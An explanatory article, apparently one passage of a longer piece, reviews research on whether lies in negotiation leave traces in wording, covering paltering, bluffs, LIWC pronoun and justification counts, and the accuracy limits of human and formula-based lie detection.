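# Can deception in a negotiation be read from the words? Pronouns, justifications and other text cues

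## How negotiators mislead, and how text is searched for signs of it

In a negotiation, each party usually knows something the other would like to know, such as what an item cost or the lowest price a seller would take. Each therefore has a reason to mislead and a reason to watch for deception by the other. For several decades psychologists, and more recently computational linguists (who study language with computer programs), have looked for signs of deception in wording, such as how often a speaker uses "I", how long a message is, and how many reasons come with an offer. A cue is a feature of a text that researchers claim is more common in lies or in truths. Cues matter most to someone who has to accept or refuse a deal based on what the other party has written.

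### Ways of misleading a buyer

A seller paid 600 for a used bicycle, will accept no less than 700, and has advertised it at 950. The buyer knows only the advertised price and asks what the bicycle cost. If the seller answers, "I paid 900 for it," that is a lie, a statement the speaker believes is false, made so that the other person will believe it. If the buyer instead remarks that a bicycle like this must have cost 900 and the seller lets the remark pass, that is an omission, which misleads by leaving out a fact without stating anything false. The seller could also answer, "The shop in town sells this model for 900." This may be true, but it will probably still give the buyer the wrong idea of what the seller paid. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016), in *Artful Paltering*, call this paltering, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. Finally, "I can't go below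 850" is a bluff about the seller's limit, which is 700.

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. A seller who misremembers the price and sincerely reports 900 is mistaken, not lying. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) argue in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* that someone who makes a claim they believe is false is deceiving, even if the claim happens to be correct. Checking the facts therefore does not settle whether a message was honest.

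Paltering seems to be common. Of 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School, 52% told Rogers and colleagues that they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, 57% that they misled by omission, and 21% that they lied. People may under-report plain lies, but an online experiment by the same team also suggests that people prefer paltering to lying. Participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start, and earned a dollar if it sold. Telling the truth gave them a 30% chance of selling. When the alternative was a lie ("This car has never had problems") with an 80% chance, 55% chose it. When the alternative was a true but evasive remark about how well the car drove, with a 60% chance, 71% chose it. Some participants seem to have given up a better chance of earning the dollar to avoid saying something false.

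The team also ran a face-to-face experiment in which 80 students played the owners of a plot of land that was worth far more to a commercial developer than to a builder of houses. The students asked the buyer, coached by the researchers, about plans for the plot. When the buyer admitted to a commercial plan, the students would accept $53.6 million on average. When the buyer lied, they would accept $45.2 million. When the buyer said only, "We have only ever developed residential property before," they would accept $46.5 million, which was not significantly different from the figure after the lie. This palter lowered the sellers' price by about $7 million, but a search for traces of false statements might miss it because it was true.

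These results need some care, partly because one of the five authors is Francesca Gino. In 2023 Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, presented evidence of data tampering in four retracted papers that she had co-authored. The paltering paper is not one of them. FORRT's *Artful paltering*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists one successful replication, but it tested whether people judge palterers and liars to be equally unethical, so the evidence for the price effect still comes only from the 80 students.

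Bluffs are harder to classify. If the seller would take 700, "I can't go below 850" meets the definition of a lie. But many negotiators expect some misdirection about bottom lines, and professional rules for lawyers, which generally forbid lies about material facts, leave room for it. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that negotiate, is stricter. Its scoring instructions count a false claim about one's own limits or alternatives, or an invented boss who will not approve the deal, as a lie if the speaker presents it as concrete fact. In *Does It Matter What People Lie About?*, Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska presented a range of common negotiation lies to 832 German students and to 885 people in Germany, Italy and the United States. Respondents were generally readier to call a lie immoral than to let the deceived party cancel the contract. If researchers studying text cues treat bluffs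 as normal bargaining, they put false statements in the honest group, which may shrink or shift any difference in wording between honest and deceptive texts.

### A game in which the experimenter knows the truth

To compare lies with truths, a researcher has to know which messages are lies, and in most real negotiations only the speaker knows. Bargaining experiments avoid this problem by using a variant of the ultimatum game. In the standard version, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing. In *Deception and Its Detection Effects of Monetary Incentives and Personal Relationship History*, Van Swol, Malhotra and Braun (2012) gave the sender an amount of money to divide. The receiver knew there was money but not exactly how much, so the sender could deceive the receiver about the total. Some pairs were friends and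 others were strangers.

Suppose the sum is 6 dollars and the sender offers 2. "They gave me 4, so here's half" is a lie. "Here's 2 dollars for you," with no mention of the total, is an omission that lets the receiver assume the split is fair. "I got 6 and I'd like to keep 4" is greedy but honest. The experimenter can sort each case by comparing the recorded conversation with the sum handed over. Researchers who use this game usually sort conversations into lies, omissions and truths, which leaves no category for paltering. A sender who truthfully remarks that the experimenters are not very generous, and then offers 2 dollars, would be hard to classify.

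In the hidden-sum game, senders decide for themselves whether to lie, and real money depends on their lies. In many other deception experiments, the researcher tells some participants to lie, so they have little reason to feel guilty and perhaps not much reason to be convincing. But because senders in the hidden-sum game choose whether to lie, it is hard to tell why liars might use different words. The cause could be the lying, but people who are willing to lie may also talk differently anyway, or a stingy offer may take more defending whether or not the sender is honest about it. Senders also have only one fact to hide, a number, whereas a real seller may be hiding several things at once.

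### Counting words

Once the conversations are sorted, researchers often measure the wording with a program called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count). According to LIWC's *How It Works*, the current version compares each word of a text with more than 100 dictionaries, or word lists, and reports the percentage of the text's words that match each one. If 50 words in a speech of 1,000 are on the positive emotion list, the score is 5.0%. One word can belong to several lists. The program does not assess whether a sentence is true, or what it means beyond the words it contains.

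The calculation is easy to do by hand. "I paid 900 for it myself, so I can't go lower" has 11 words if the figure counts as one. Three of them ("I", "myself", "I") are first-person words, so the first-person score is 3/11, or 27%. "They paid 900 for it, so the price can't go lower" also has 11 words, but none are first-person, so its first-person score is zero. Its one third-person pronoun, "they", gives it a third-person score of 9%. Both sentences contain one negation, "can't".

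Velutharambath and colleagues collect claimed cues to deception from earlier research, including fewer first-person pronouns, more third-person pronouns and more negations in lies. Suppose one bicycle seller writes "I paid 900 for it" and another writes "They paid 900 for it." A reader who applied the pronoun cues would distrust the second sentence. But the first is false if the seller paid 600, and the second is true if the seller is clearing out a garage for parents who did pay 900. The pronoun depends first on who bought the bicycle, and each sentence has the same pronoun count whether it is true or false.

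Message length also matters, because in an 11-word message adding or dropping a single "I" changes the score by about nine percentage points. LIWC's own guidance calls the program a relatively crude instrument, advises some scepticism about any text of fewer than 25 to 50 words, and notes that results become more trustworthy as the text gets longer. Many negotiation messages are shorter than 25 words. The same guidance reports that confident people of higher social standing tend to use "me" words at relatively low rates, so a low first-person score might reflect an honest seller's confidence.

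Pronouns are function words, the small grammatical words that also include articles, prepositions and conjunctions. Justifications are harder for a program to count, because they are defined by their content. A justification is a reason offered in support of an offer or demand, however it is worded. A causal word, such as "because" or "since", marks a cause or reason. "I paid 900 for it myself. I'm not going lower" contains a justification but no causal word, while "I can't go lower because I just can't" contains a causal word but no real justification. A program whose list of causal words includes "since" would also count "I've had it since March", although the sentence gives only a date. Counting justifications takes a person, or a much more sophisticated program, to read the conversation and decide what supports what. Two studies can therefore reach opposite answers on whether liars give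 more reasons simply because one counted justifications and the other counted causal words.

### How much a cue is worth

Suppose first-person words make up 8% of honest messages and 7% of lies, on average. The usefulness of that gap depends on how widely individual messages vary around those averages. The effect size, g, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures that variation. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, g is 0.2, conventionally a small effect. With bell-shaped scores and equal numbers of lies and truths, a reader who used the midpoint between the averages as a cutoff would classify about 54 messages in 100 correctly, compared with 50 by guessing. A difference can be real, in that it would appear again in a second large sample, and still be nearly useless for judging a single message.

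People without any such aid do about as well. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who had to tell lies from truths in real time with no training or equipment. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, correctly identifying 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Bond and DePaulo also express this as an advantage over chance of about 0.40 standard deviations, which they regard as more than trivial. That figure can't be compared with the effect size of a cue, because it is based on the spread among judges, while a cue's effect size is based on the spread among messages.

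The gap between 61% and 47% reflects truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest whether or not they are. If half the messages had been lies, the judges would have called about 57% of all messages true. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people accept most statements at face value and rarely question them. Van Swol and colleagues found the same tendency in the hidden-sum game. Receivers detected deception no better than chance, and friends trusted each other more than strangers did but were no better at detecting it. Many receivers still judged honest partners correctly, because most senders were honest and the receivers were inclined to believe them. Velutharambath and colleagues found a similar bias in large language models, which labelled most texts truthful when given a plain instruction to classify them. Prompting the models to reason step by step made them lean towards calling texts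 deceptive.

Truth bias can be sensible, depending on the base rate, which is the share of messages that are deceptive. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 messages are lies and that a reader performs as well as the average judge. The reader flags 141 of the lies, so recall, the share of lies flagged, is 47%. The reader also flags 273 of the 700 honest messages, so precision, the share of flagged messages that are lies, is 141 out of 414, or 34%. If only 100 of the messages are lies, precision drops to 12%. Someone who believed every message would be right 70% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, but would never catch a lie. A lie detector's accuracy figure is therefore of little use without the base rate.

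People may do so poorly at catching lies because they look at the wrong signs, in which case a program that looked at the right ones could do much better. Or there may be few good signs to look at. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested these two explanations in four meta-analyses and mainly supported the second, finding that people seldom rely on the wrong cues but that the cues liars give off are faint. Much of that evidence concerns behaviour that judges could see and hear, so it does not rule out some pattern in written words too slight or too dull for a human reader to notice.

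Researchers hold three broad views on whether deception leaves a pattern in a speaker's words. Some think the mental effort and discomfort of lying change a speaker's words involuntarily, and that the change shows up in small words speakers hardly monitor. Others think deceivers choose their words to persuade, so a longer message or an extra reason is a tactic aimed at the listener. Sceptics think word counts are almost useless for judging honesty, and that reported successes come largely from peculiarities of the texts collected.

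## The view that lying changes a speaker's words involuntarily

Some psychologists believe that liars can plan what they say but have much less control over how they say it. The best known is James Pennebaker, a social psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin who helped develop LIWC. In *Lying Words*, Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues (2003) trace the idea to Freud, who described a doctor treating a rich patient through a long illness. The doctor claimed to have the patient's interests at heart, but remarked, "I hope you will not soon leave your bed." Their modern example is Susan Smith, who drowned her two children in 1994 and told reporters that someone had kidnapped them. "They needed me," she said. Relatives usually speak of a missing person in the present tense, and FBI agents thought her use of the past tense suggested that she already saw the children as dead.

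Anecdotes like these are easy to find once the truth has come out. Newman and colleagues looked for a pattern in ordinary words that would separate lies from truths across many speakers and topics. They based their predictions on three things that might happen in a liar's mind.

### Distance, effort and guilt

The first proposed cause is distancing. Saying "I" links a speaker more closely to a statement, and liars may avoid it because they don't want to be tied to the claim or because they have no personal experience of what they are describing. Lies should therefore contain fewer first-person words. A bicycle seller who never paid 900 might write "It cost 900" where an honest one would write "I paid 900 for it." Older research also led psychologists to expect more references to other people, as liars turn attention away from themselves. In *What Lies Beneath*, a study of online dating profiles,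 Toma and Hancock (2012) add a rise in negations such as "not" and "never", which they interpret as a lack of commitment to the statement.

Mental effort could change the wording too. An honest seller remembers buying the bicycle, while a liar has to invent the purchase, keep the details consistent and try to sound natural. Newman and colleagues argue that this effort leaves liars less able to draw distinctions, such as between what happened and what did not. Exclusive words mark those distinctions, so lies should contain fewer of them. They should also contain more verbs of motion, such as "walk" and "go", because simple actions are easy to string together. "I walked home" takes less effort than "Usually I take the bus, but it was such a nice day." Toma and Hancock also expect lies to be shorter, at least when nobody is replying, because a short story gives the liar fewer chances to make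 a mistake.

The remaining cause is guilt or anxiety. In diary studies, people reported some discomfort while telling everyday lies and just afterwards. If that feeling affects their choice of words, lies should contain more negative emotion words, such as "hate" and "worthless".

This last prediction seems to fit bargaining least well. A negotiator who regards bluffing as normal may feel no guilt, and an honest seller may be upset about having to sell. Skillicorn and Lamb (2013), in *Extending Textual Models of Deception to Interrogation Settings*, point out that most everyday lies are white lies that cause little distress, while a truthful confession can be full of negative emotion. They are similarly cautious about linking lies to effort, since some lies are easy to tell and some truths are hard to put into words.

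### Why small words were thought hard to control

Pronouns and similar cues would be of little use if liars could easily adjust them. The argument that they can't rests mainly on how people produce function words, which include pronouns. According to Skillicorn and Lamb, an English speaker knows perhaps 100,000 words, and only about 500 of them are function words, but these make up 55% of what people say and write. People choose them quickly and rarely notice them. Toma and Hancock point out that learners of foreign languages struggle with function words however hard they try. They add that liars don't know which words are supposed to give them away, so they wouldn't know what to change even if they could.

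Krakovsky (2013), in *Choose Your Words Wisely to Win a Negotiation*, also reports Pennebaker's suggestion, based on evidence from brain damage, that function words are closely tied to social behaviour. People with severe damage to Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe, lose their social skills and their ability to retrieve these words. Someone with this damage might say, "Want … see … movie … week."

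This argument applies to pronouns and exclusive words, but not to negative emotion words or verbs of motion, which are content words and easier to choose deliberately. It also shows only that speakers don't monitor their function words. Testing whether lying changes those words requires an experiment.

### Five samples of lies and truths

Newman and colleagues collected 568 texts from 287 American undergraduates in five samples. Three samples were about abortion, with 101 students speaking on video, 44 typing and 55 writing by hand. Each student gave their real opinion and also argued for the opposite one as if they believed it. In the fourth sample, 27 students described on video two people they liked and two they disliked, reversing their real feelings for one of each pair. In the fifth, a mock theft, the researchers had half of 60 students take a dollar from a book, and then all 60 told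 an interrogator that they had not taken any money.

The researchers ran every text through LIWC and kept 29 of its categories, dropping those that reflected the topic (such as religion), were very rare, or might be affected by the transcriber. They then converted each score into standard deviations above or below its own sample's average to compare spoken and written texts.

To build a classifier, they fitted a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate two groups, on four of the five samples. They then used those weights on the sample they had left out, and repeated the procedure until each sample had been the one left out. The formula for the videotaped abortion statements, for example, came from the other four samples:

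score = 0.452 × exclusive words + 0.270 × sensation words − 0.268 × negative emotion words − 0.310 × motion verbs

A higher score means the text is more likely to be true. A speaker who uses "but" and "except" more than average gains points, and one who uses a lot of motion verbs loses points.

The table shows how often each formula was right on the sample not used to build it. It also shows the gap, in standard deviations, between truths and lies for the five cues that mattered most. A positive number means the words were more common in truths.

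| | Abortion, video | Abortion, typed | Abortion, handwritten | Friends | Mock theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 202 | 88 | 110 | 108 | 60 |
| First-person singular | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.02 | −0.24 |
| Third-person pronouns | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.24 | −0.21 |
| Exclusive words | 0.40 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Negative emotion words | −0.19 | −0.27 | −0.42 | 0.40 | −0.33 |
| Motion verbs | −0.14 | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.40 | −0.29 |
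| Correct on the unseen sample | 59% | 59% | 67% | 53% | 48% |

The formulas beat chance on all three abortion samples but not on the other two. Exclusive words were the only category to appear in all five formulas, and they had the largest average gap between truths and lies, at 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for "I" and 0.2 or less for the rest. But in the descriptions of friends, the rates of exclusive words and "I" were almost the same in truths and lies, and in the mock theft the liars said "I" more often than the innocent students.

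Liars used fewer third-person pronouns overall, although earlier work had led the researchers to expect more. They suggest that the topic may be responsible, because someone inventing an opinion on abortion might make it more concrete by writing "my sister" where an honest writer would write "she". They admit that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

The paper's best-known figures are 61% correct overall and 67% for the 400 texts on a single topic, abortion. Both come from one general formula, which the researchers fitted to all 568 texts using the five cues in the table. The figures therefore measure accuracy on texts that had helped to set the formula's weights. In the tests on unseen samples, accuracy averaged about 58% overall and about 61% for abortion.

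Untrained readers still did worse. Groups of seven to nine judges read each of the 400 abortion texts, and their majority verdicts were right 52% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. They showed the familiar truth bias, believing 74% of the truths and 71% of the lies. The general formula mistook lies for truths about as often as it mistook truths for lies. This is an advantage over human readers, though the formula had been trained on these texts and the judges had not.

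In four of the samples, the same students produced both the lies and the truths, so the differences can't be due to liars being a different kind of person. But a student arguing against their own opinion is also making an unfamiliar case. People often have qualifications ready for a view they really hold ("I'm in favour, except when…") and may have none for one they have just adopted. A student who openly defended the other side in a debating club might leave out the same words without deceiving anyone. This could explain why the formulas worked on abortion and not elsewhere. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that further research would have to separate the signs of lying in general from those specific to lying about abortion.

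They also cite the close agreement among the five formulas (0.93, where 1 is perfect) as a sign that the cues hold across situations. But any two of the formulas were fitted on three of the same samples, so some agreement was guaranteed. The students also had almost nothing at stake, since the most any of them could expect for a convincing lie was a dollar.

Even taken at face value, 61% accuracy would not help a buyer much. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 messages are lies. The general formula correctly classified 59% of lies and 62% of truths, so it would flag 177 lies and 266 honest messages. Only 40% of the flagged messages would be lies, somewhat better than the 34% for an average human judge.

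### Dating profiles

Toma and Hancock tested the idea on people who had chosen whether to lie. They recruited 80 online daters in New York and kept the 78 who had written something about themselves in their profiles. They measured and weighed the daters and took their ages from their driving licences. They scored each dater's deception by the gap between these figures and the ones in the profile. Then they ran the self-descriptions, which averaged 156 words, through LIWC.

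Daters with higher deception scores used fewer first-person words and more negations, as the distancing explanation predicts. They also wrote less. Exclusive words, the most useful cue in the 2003 samples, were unrelated to deception scores, as were motion verbs. Toma and Hancock suggest that having as long as they like to write a profile spares daters most of the mental effort of lying. Most written negotiation also gives people time to compose what they say, since a seller can spend an hour on an email.

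Contrary to the prediction, more deceptive daters used fewer negative emotion words. Toma and Hancock's explanation is that gloomy words make a profile less attractive, and that daters can control content words easily enough to leave them out. That is plausible, but it makes the emotion cue hard to test. If more negative words count as an involuntary sign of guilt and fewer count as good self-presentation, almost any result would fit.

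The researchers used the four cues that had worked to sort the same 78 profiles into more and less deceptive halves, and got 63% right. Student judges who read the self-descriptions got 48.7% right. The researchers had no second set of profiles to test the cues on, and because they chose four cues from so few profiles, accuracy would probably be lower on new ones.

It is also unclear what the cues reflected. The daters lied in the boxes for height, weight and age, but rated the accuracy of their written self-descriptions at 4.79 out of 5. If they rated themselves honestly, the cues appeared in text that was mostly true. Toma and Hancock think the discomfort of lying in one part of a profile affects the rest. But people who understate their weight by a few pounds may also tend to write shorter and more guarded self-descriptions. This study can't separate the two explanations, because each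 dater wrote only one profile.

### What negotiators are told

These ideas have also reached general audiences. The Marginalian (2014), a culture website, summarised a TED-Ed animation in which Noah Zandan gave four signs of lying. Liars mention themselves less and other people more, are more negative, explain events in simple terms, and use long, convoluted sentences. The first three signs correspond to distancing, guilt and effort. The fourth is hard to reconcile with the third, because convoluted sentences should also take effort to build.

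The version most familiar to negotiators is in *Never Split the Difference*, by Chris Voss, a former FBI hostage negotiator, and Raz. They write that liars use more words than truth-tellers and far more third-person pronouns, to distance themselves from the lie, and that liars tend to speak in more complex sentences to win over a suspicious listener. In the passage, which Bennett Ink quotes in the blog post *The language of lying*, Voss credits Deepak Malhotra of Harvard Business School and his co-authors, whose hidden-sum experiment gave the "Pinocchio effect" its name. Lawyers Mutual's *How To Tell If Someone Is Lying*, written for attorneys, and Time's *3 Dead Simple Ways to Catch a Liar in the Act* rely on the same experiment, so their agreement with Voss is not independent evidence.

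Voss attributes liars' pronoun use to distancing, the same involuntary process that Newman and colleagues proposed, although the liars they studied used fewer third-person pronouns. He explains wordiness differently. In MasterClass' *Chris Voss on How to Deal With a Liar*, he says that liars are worried and so have to work harder to convince the listener, which makes the extra words at least partly a tactic.

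*Deception… A reality of mediation* (2006), an Advocate Magazine article for lawyers who negotiate through mediators, gives nearly the opposite advice on length from Voss's book, which treats talkativeness as a sign of deception. The article lists speaking for a shorter time as a sign, on the ground that deceivers want to disclose less. It also lists using "I" less and "we" more, but as cues that deceivers produce strategically. Only negative words such as "no" and "can't" appear among the involuntary cues. The article relies on interpersonal deception theory, developed by the communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon, which holds that deceivers manage their behaviour on purpose but still give some signs away involuntarily.

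Research on length is similarly divided. Toma and Hancock found that the more deceptive daters wrote less, but they cite earlier work by Hancock in which liars wrote more during live online conversations. They think the difference depends on whether someone is replying to the writer. If so, neither pattern can hold for negotiation in general, which includes both quick chat messages and carefully drafted proposals.

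Voss's firm, the Black Swan Group, puts less weight on spotting lies than readers of the book might expect. In *How to Deal with a Negotiator Who Lies* (2015), the firm advises negotiators to ask how the other side will carry out its promises. It says this focus lets them worry far less about whether the other side is lying.

### Rank, attention and the word "I"

The main objection to the pronoun cue is that people's use of "I" varies for many reasons unrelated to honesty, including rank, which matters in negotiation. *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies* (Kacewicz, Pennebaker, Graesser and colleagues, 2014) reports five studies of conversations and messages. Higher-ranking people used pronouns that showed more attention to others and less to themselves than lower-ranking people did. According to *The Powerless I* in The American Scholar, high-status speakers used "I", "me"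 and "my" less and "you", "we" and "us" more. The pattern held in person and in writing, including real emails such as those between a student and a professor. In some of the studies the researchers assigned status, so rank seems to affect pronoun use, not just correlate with it.

Voss and Raz also teach that a negotiator who keeps saying "I", "me" and "my" probably has to get someone else's approval, while one who prefers "we", "they" and "them" is more likely to be a shrewd decision maker keeping options open. This rule conflicts with the deception rule. Suppose a sales assistant writes, "I've asked my manager and I can't go below 850," and the owner of another shop writes, "We don't go below 850." The assistant sounds more honest under the deception rule but merely junior under the rank rule, and either of them could be bluffing. A buyer who applied only the deception rule would tend to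 trust junior staff and suspect their bosses.

UT Austin News' *Word Choice Detects Everything from Love to Lies to Leadership* (2011) introduced Pennebaker's work by saying that people's words can reveal their honesty or their status in a group. Both claims come from his research and may be true on average, but a reader can't tell from a stranger's single message whether honesty or status explains the wording.

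Attention also affects word choice in other ways. Newman and colleagues mention experiments in which self-awareness increased people's use of "I", and research in which poets who later killed themselves used "I" more often than other poets did. In a conversation, the other person's words also affect the speaker's. Skillicorn and Lamb note that a question beginning "Did you…" more or less forces an answer containing "I" or "we", and that people copy each other's phrases even when they are trying not to. So the lack of control that is supposed to reveal deception in function words also allows the other person to influence them.

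An experiment on bargaining by instant message gives some idea of how strongly negotiators could influence each other's wording. Krakovsky describes a study by Molly Ireland and Marlone Henderson in which 128 students had to agree on travel plans with an opponent who wanted the opposite. The more similar two negotiators were in their use of function words, the more likely they were to reach an impasse, while the number of function words they used made no difference. The study did not test for lies. But if each side's pronouns depend partly on the other's, a pronoun count from one side's messages also partly reflects the other side's wording.

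In some dialogues the cue may reverse. Skillicorn and Lamb describe an earlier analysis of testimony to the Gomery Commission, a Canadian inquiry into alleged government corruption, in which "I" and exclusive words appeared to increase with deception. This is weak evidence, because nobody knew for certain which witnesses were lying. The analysts changed the model to look for increases, and its ranking then roughly agreed with estimates in the media. Still, a rise in some settings and a fall in others could explain why an earlier meta-analysis of 12 estimates found an average difference of almost exactly zero in how often liars and truth-tellers refer to themselves. The individual estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Newman and colleagues blamed inconsistent measurement, because some of the studies had counted pronouns and others had counted sentences about the speaker.

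### Comparing speakers with themselves

One reply to the objection about rank is to compare speakers with how they usually talk. If the shop owner always writes "we", then "we" in a message about price isn't evidence of deception, but a sudden switch from "I" to "we" might be. This is now standard advice. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, lists establishing a baseline as the first of six steps for spotting a lie, and compares it to the procedure in a polygraph test. Skillicorn and Lamb similarly argue that a single "I" means more in business writing, where the word is rare, than in a blog, so scores can rank similar documents against each other but can't show that any one of them is deceptive.

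The most direct test of a personal model used Donald Trump's tweets from his first term as US president. *A Personal Model of Trumpery* (van der Zee, Poppe and colleagues, 2022) compared the wording of tweets that fact-checkers had judged correct or incorrect. The model correctly classified 73% of the 469 tweets in the first study. In the second study, it correctly classified 74% of tweets that had not been used to build it. That was 5 percentage points better than models from earlier research, so tailoring the model to one man helped slightly.

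The researchers conclude that the incorrect tweets were not random mistakes. But an incorrect tweet is not necessarily a lie, because a politician may sincerely make more errors on some subjects than on others and write about those subjects in a different style. Van der Zee told PsyPost, in *Study suggests Trump's false tweets were mostly intentional lies, not accidents*, that Trump probably did not write all the tweets himself, and that cleaner data might have produced a higher score. The method also needs hundreds of messages by one person, each already marked true or false, so a buyer who has exchanged six emails with a seller could not use it.

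An easier method is to compare the doubtful statement with one from the same speaker that is known to be true. *A comparable truth baseline improves truth/lie discrimination* (2022) describes two experiments. In the first, truthful statements contained more detail than the same speaker's baseline, and lies contained less, particularly about places, sights and actions. Liars did not adjust their lies to match the baseline. This gives some support to using a baseline, though the cue was the amount of detail, not the number of pronouns. In the second experiment, having a baseline did not make people more accurate at judging whether statements were true.

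## The view that deceivers choose their words to persuade

Most of the students in Newman and colleagues' samples spoke to a camera or wrote an essay and got no reply, whereas negotiators do. A seller who writes "I paid 900 for it" may be asked, "Do you still have the receipt?", and then has to come up with an answer. On the strategic view, this back and forth shapes the wording of a lie at least as much as the liar's discomfort does, because deceivers watch how the person they want to convince reacts and say whatever seems likely to work.

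### Three accounts of a persuasive lie

Buller and Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory describes this process in the most detail. *Interpersonal Deception* compares a deceptive conversation to a game in which each side responds to the other's moves. The deceiver has to tell the story, look sincere, keep the conversation going and check whether the listener believes it, all at once. If the listener seems doubtful, the theory predicts that the deceiver will watch more closely and work harder at seeming credible. Deceivers can control the information they give by being vague or by distancing themselves from what they say. They can also withdraw and say less, which gives the listener less to ask about, or stay friendly and relaxed to calm suspicion. Doing all this is hard, so Burgoon and Buller expect some nervousness or clumsiness to show anyway.

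Burgoon and Buller's theory includes much of the involuntary view. Newman and colleagues thought liars avoided "I" without noticing, while Burgoon and Buller list distancing among the deliberate tactics. Under both explanations, liars use fewer first-person words, so a drop in "I" can't show which is right.

In the psychologist Bella DePaulo's self-presentation account, liars and truth-tellers both want to seem honest, but liars know their claim is false. They tend to state it with less conviction and make a more conscious effort to seem sincere. An honest seller might write, "I think it was 900, maybe a bit less, I'd have to check." A liar may see that kind of admission as a risk. Connell (2012), in *Linguistic Cues to Deception*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, cites a large meta-analysis by DePaulo and co-workers in which liars admitted to gaps in their memory less often than truth-tellers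 and gave less detail. Although this account treats liars as strategic, it does not predict that they will be long-winded.

The communication researcher Steven McCornack based information manipulation theory on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice held that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, say enough, stay relevant and be clear. In McCornack's theory, a deceiver secretly breaks at least one of these expectations. A lie breaks the first and an omission the second. If the buyer asked what the bicycle cost, "Good bikes hold their value" would avoid the question, and "a fair bit" would be unclear.

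McCornack and his co-workers revised the theory in 2014 and gave much less weight to planning. The revised version holds that speakers put a message together piece by piece from whatever they have in mind, and may start to mislead before they intend to. *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (2026), by Morrison and colleagues, was the first formal test of this version. The researchers predicted that deceptive messages would contain falsehoods most often, unclear statements less often and irrelevant ones least often, and that people would be more likely to falsify information that was more awkward in the situation. Data from two institutions confirmed both predictions. For the bicycle seller, the awkward fact is the 600, and everything else in the message (the frame size, the age, the state of the brakes) may well be true. The words counted in the whole message would then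 come mostly from honest sentences.

### What a reason does for an offer

A seller who says "I want 850, because I've just put 200 into new wheels" gives the buyer a reason to accept and something to argue about other than the price, while "I want 850" alone invites a lower counteroffer. The reason also explains the high price before the buyer asks about it. Justifications are therefore useful to liars, since a reason is easy to invent and the buyer often can't check it. But an honest seller who did buy new wheels has just as much motive to mention them. If people give more reasons whenever they have a hard case to make, a high count of reasons may be a sign of a hard case rather than a lie.

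Giving reasons is also risky for a liar. Hancock, Curry and colleagues (2008) predicted in *On Lying and Being Lied To* that liars would avoid causal words, because lying about why something happened, as well as what happened, gives them more chances to contradict themselves. Under the strategic view, deceivers may therefore give more justifications or fewer, depending on whether they worry more about failing to convince or about getting caught.

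The table compares this view's predictions with those of the involuntary view. The first two rows follow from the arguments above. The third extends those arguments to a case that Newman and colleagues did not discuss, on the assumption that doubt makes lying more stressful.

| | Lying changes words involuntarily | Deceivers choose words to persuade | Opposite signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | Fewer, because inventing a story takes effort | More if the claim is hard to check; fewer if details could expose the lie | Yes, if the claim is hard to check |
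| Reasons given | Fewer, for the same cause | More if they help to convince; fewer if they could lead to a contradiction | Yes, if the deceiver mainly wants to convince |
| After the other party shows doubt | Fewer words and reasons still, with more signs of strain | More words and reasons, aimed at the doubt, with signs of strain hidden | Yes |

### Lying to a stranger by text chat

Hancock and colleagues tested several of these predictions on pairs of students who were strangers. The students sat in separate rooms and typed messages about four topics, such as the most significant person in their life or a recent mistake. The researchers told one student in each pair to deceive their partner on two of the topics and be truthful on the other two, and gave that student about five minutes to plan. The partner did not know about these instructions. To make half of the liars try harder, the researchers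 falsely told them that skill at lying predicts success in work and friendship.

The paper's abstract gives the number of transcripts as 242, but the 33 pairs whose chats survived produced eight each, or 264 in total. The table shows the average for each topic, with the pronoun and word categories as percentages of all words.

| | Liar, being truthful | Liar, lying | Partner, hearing the truth | Partner, hearing a lie |
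|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 125 | 156 | 120 | 157 |
| First-person singular | 7.9% | 7.1% | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| Third-person pronouns | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Exclusive words | 4.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Causal words | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Questions asked | 16.4 | 15.9 | 10.8 | 15.4 |

Liars wrote about a quarter more words when lying, as the strategic view predicts for claims that a stranger can't check. They also used more third-person pronouns, though their use of "you" did not change reliably. The drop in "I" narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06) and amounts to about one fewer "I" in a chat of 156 words. In *Lies in Conversation*, an earlier paper on the same chats, Hancock, Curry and colleagues counted "I" and "we" together and found no significant change. The use of negative emotion words hardly changed, and neither did the use of exclusive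 words, the most consistent cue in Newman and colleagues' samples.

The partners' results are harder to reconcile with the involuntary view. Partners who were hearing a lie also wrote more and said "I" less, with a slightly larger drop in "I" than the liars, though they had nothing to feel guilty about or distance themselves from. They may have been copying the liars' style, or the made-up story may have drawn both people into talking about it. Either way, a program that flagged messages with few first-person words would have flagged some honest people because someone was lying to them.

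Partners also asked more questions during lies, but only when the liar had no special motivation. They asked unmotivated liars 17 questions per topic during lies and 9 during truths, and motivated liars 14 and 13. This looks like suspicion, though the partners might just have been curious. Unmotivated liars may also have invited questions by seeming involved in the conversation. The researchers could not tell whether liars wrote more because their partners asked more, or the other way round. Motivated liars did not attract extra questions, yet there was no sign that they added fewer words than unmotivated liars, so questions probably don't fully explain why liars wrote more.

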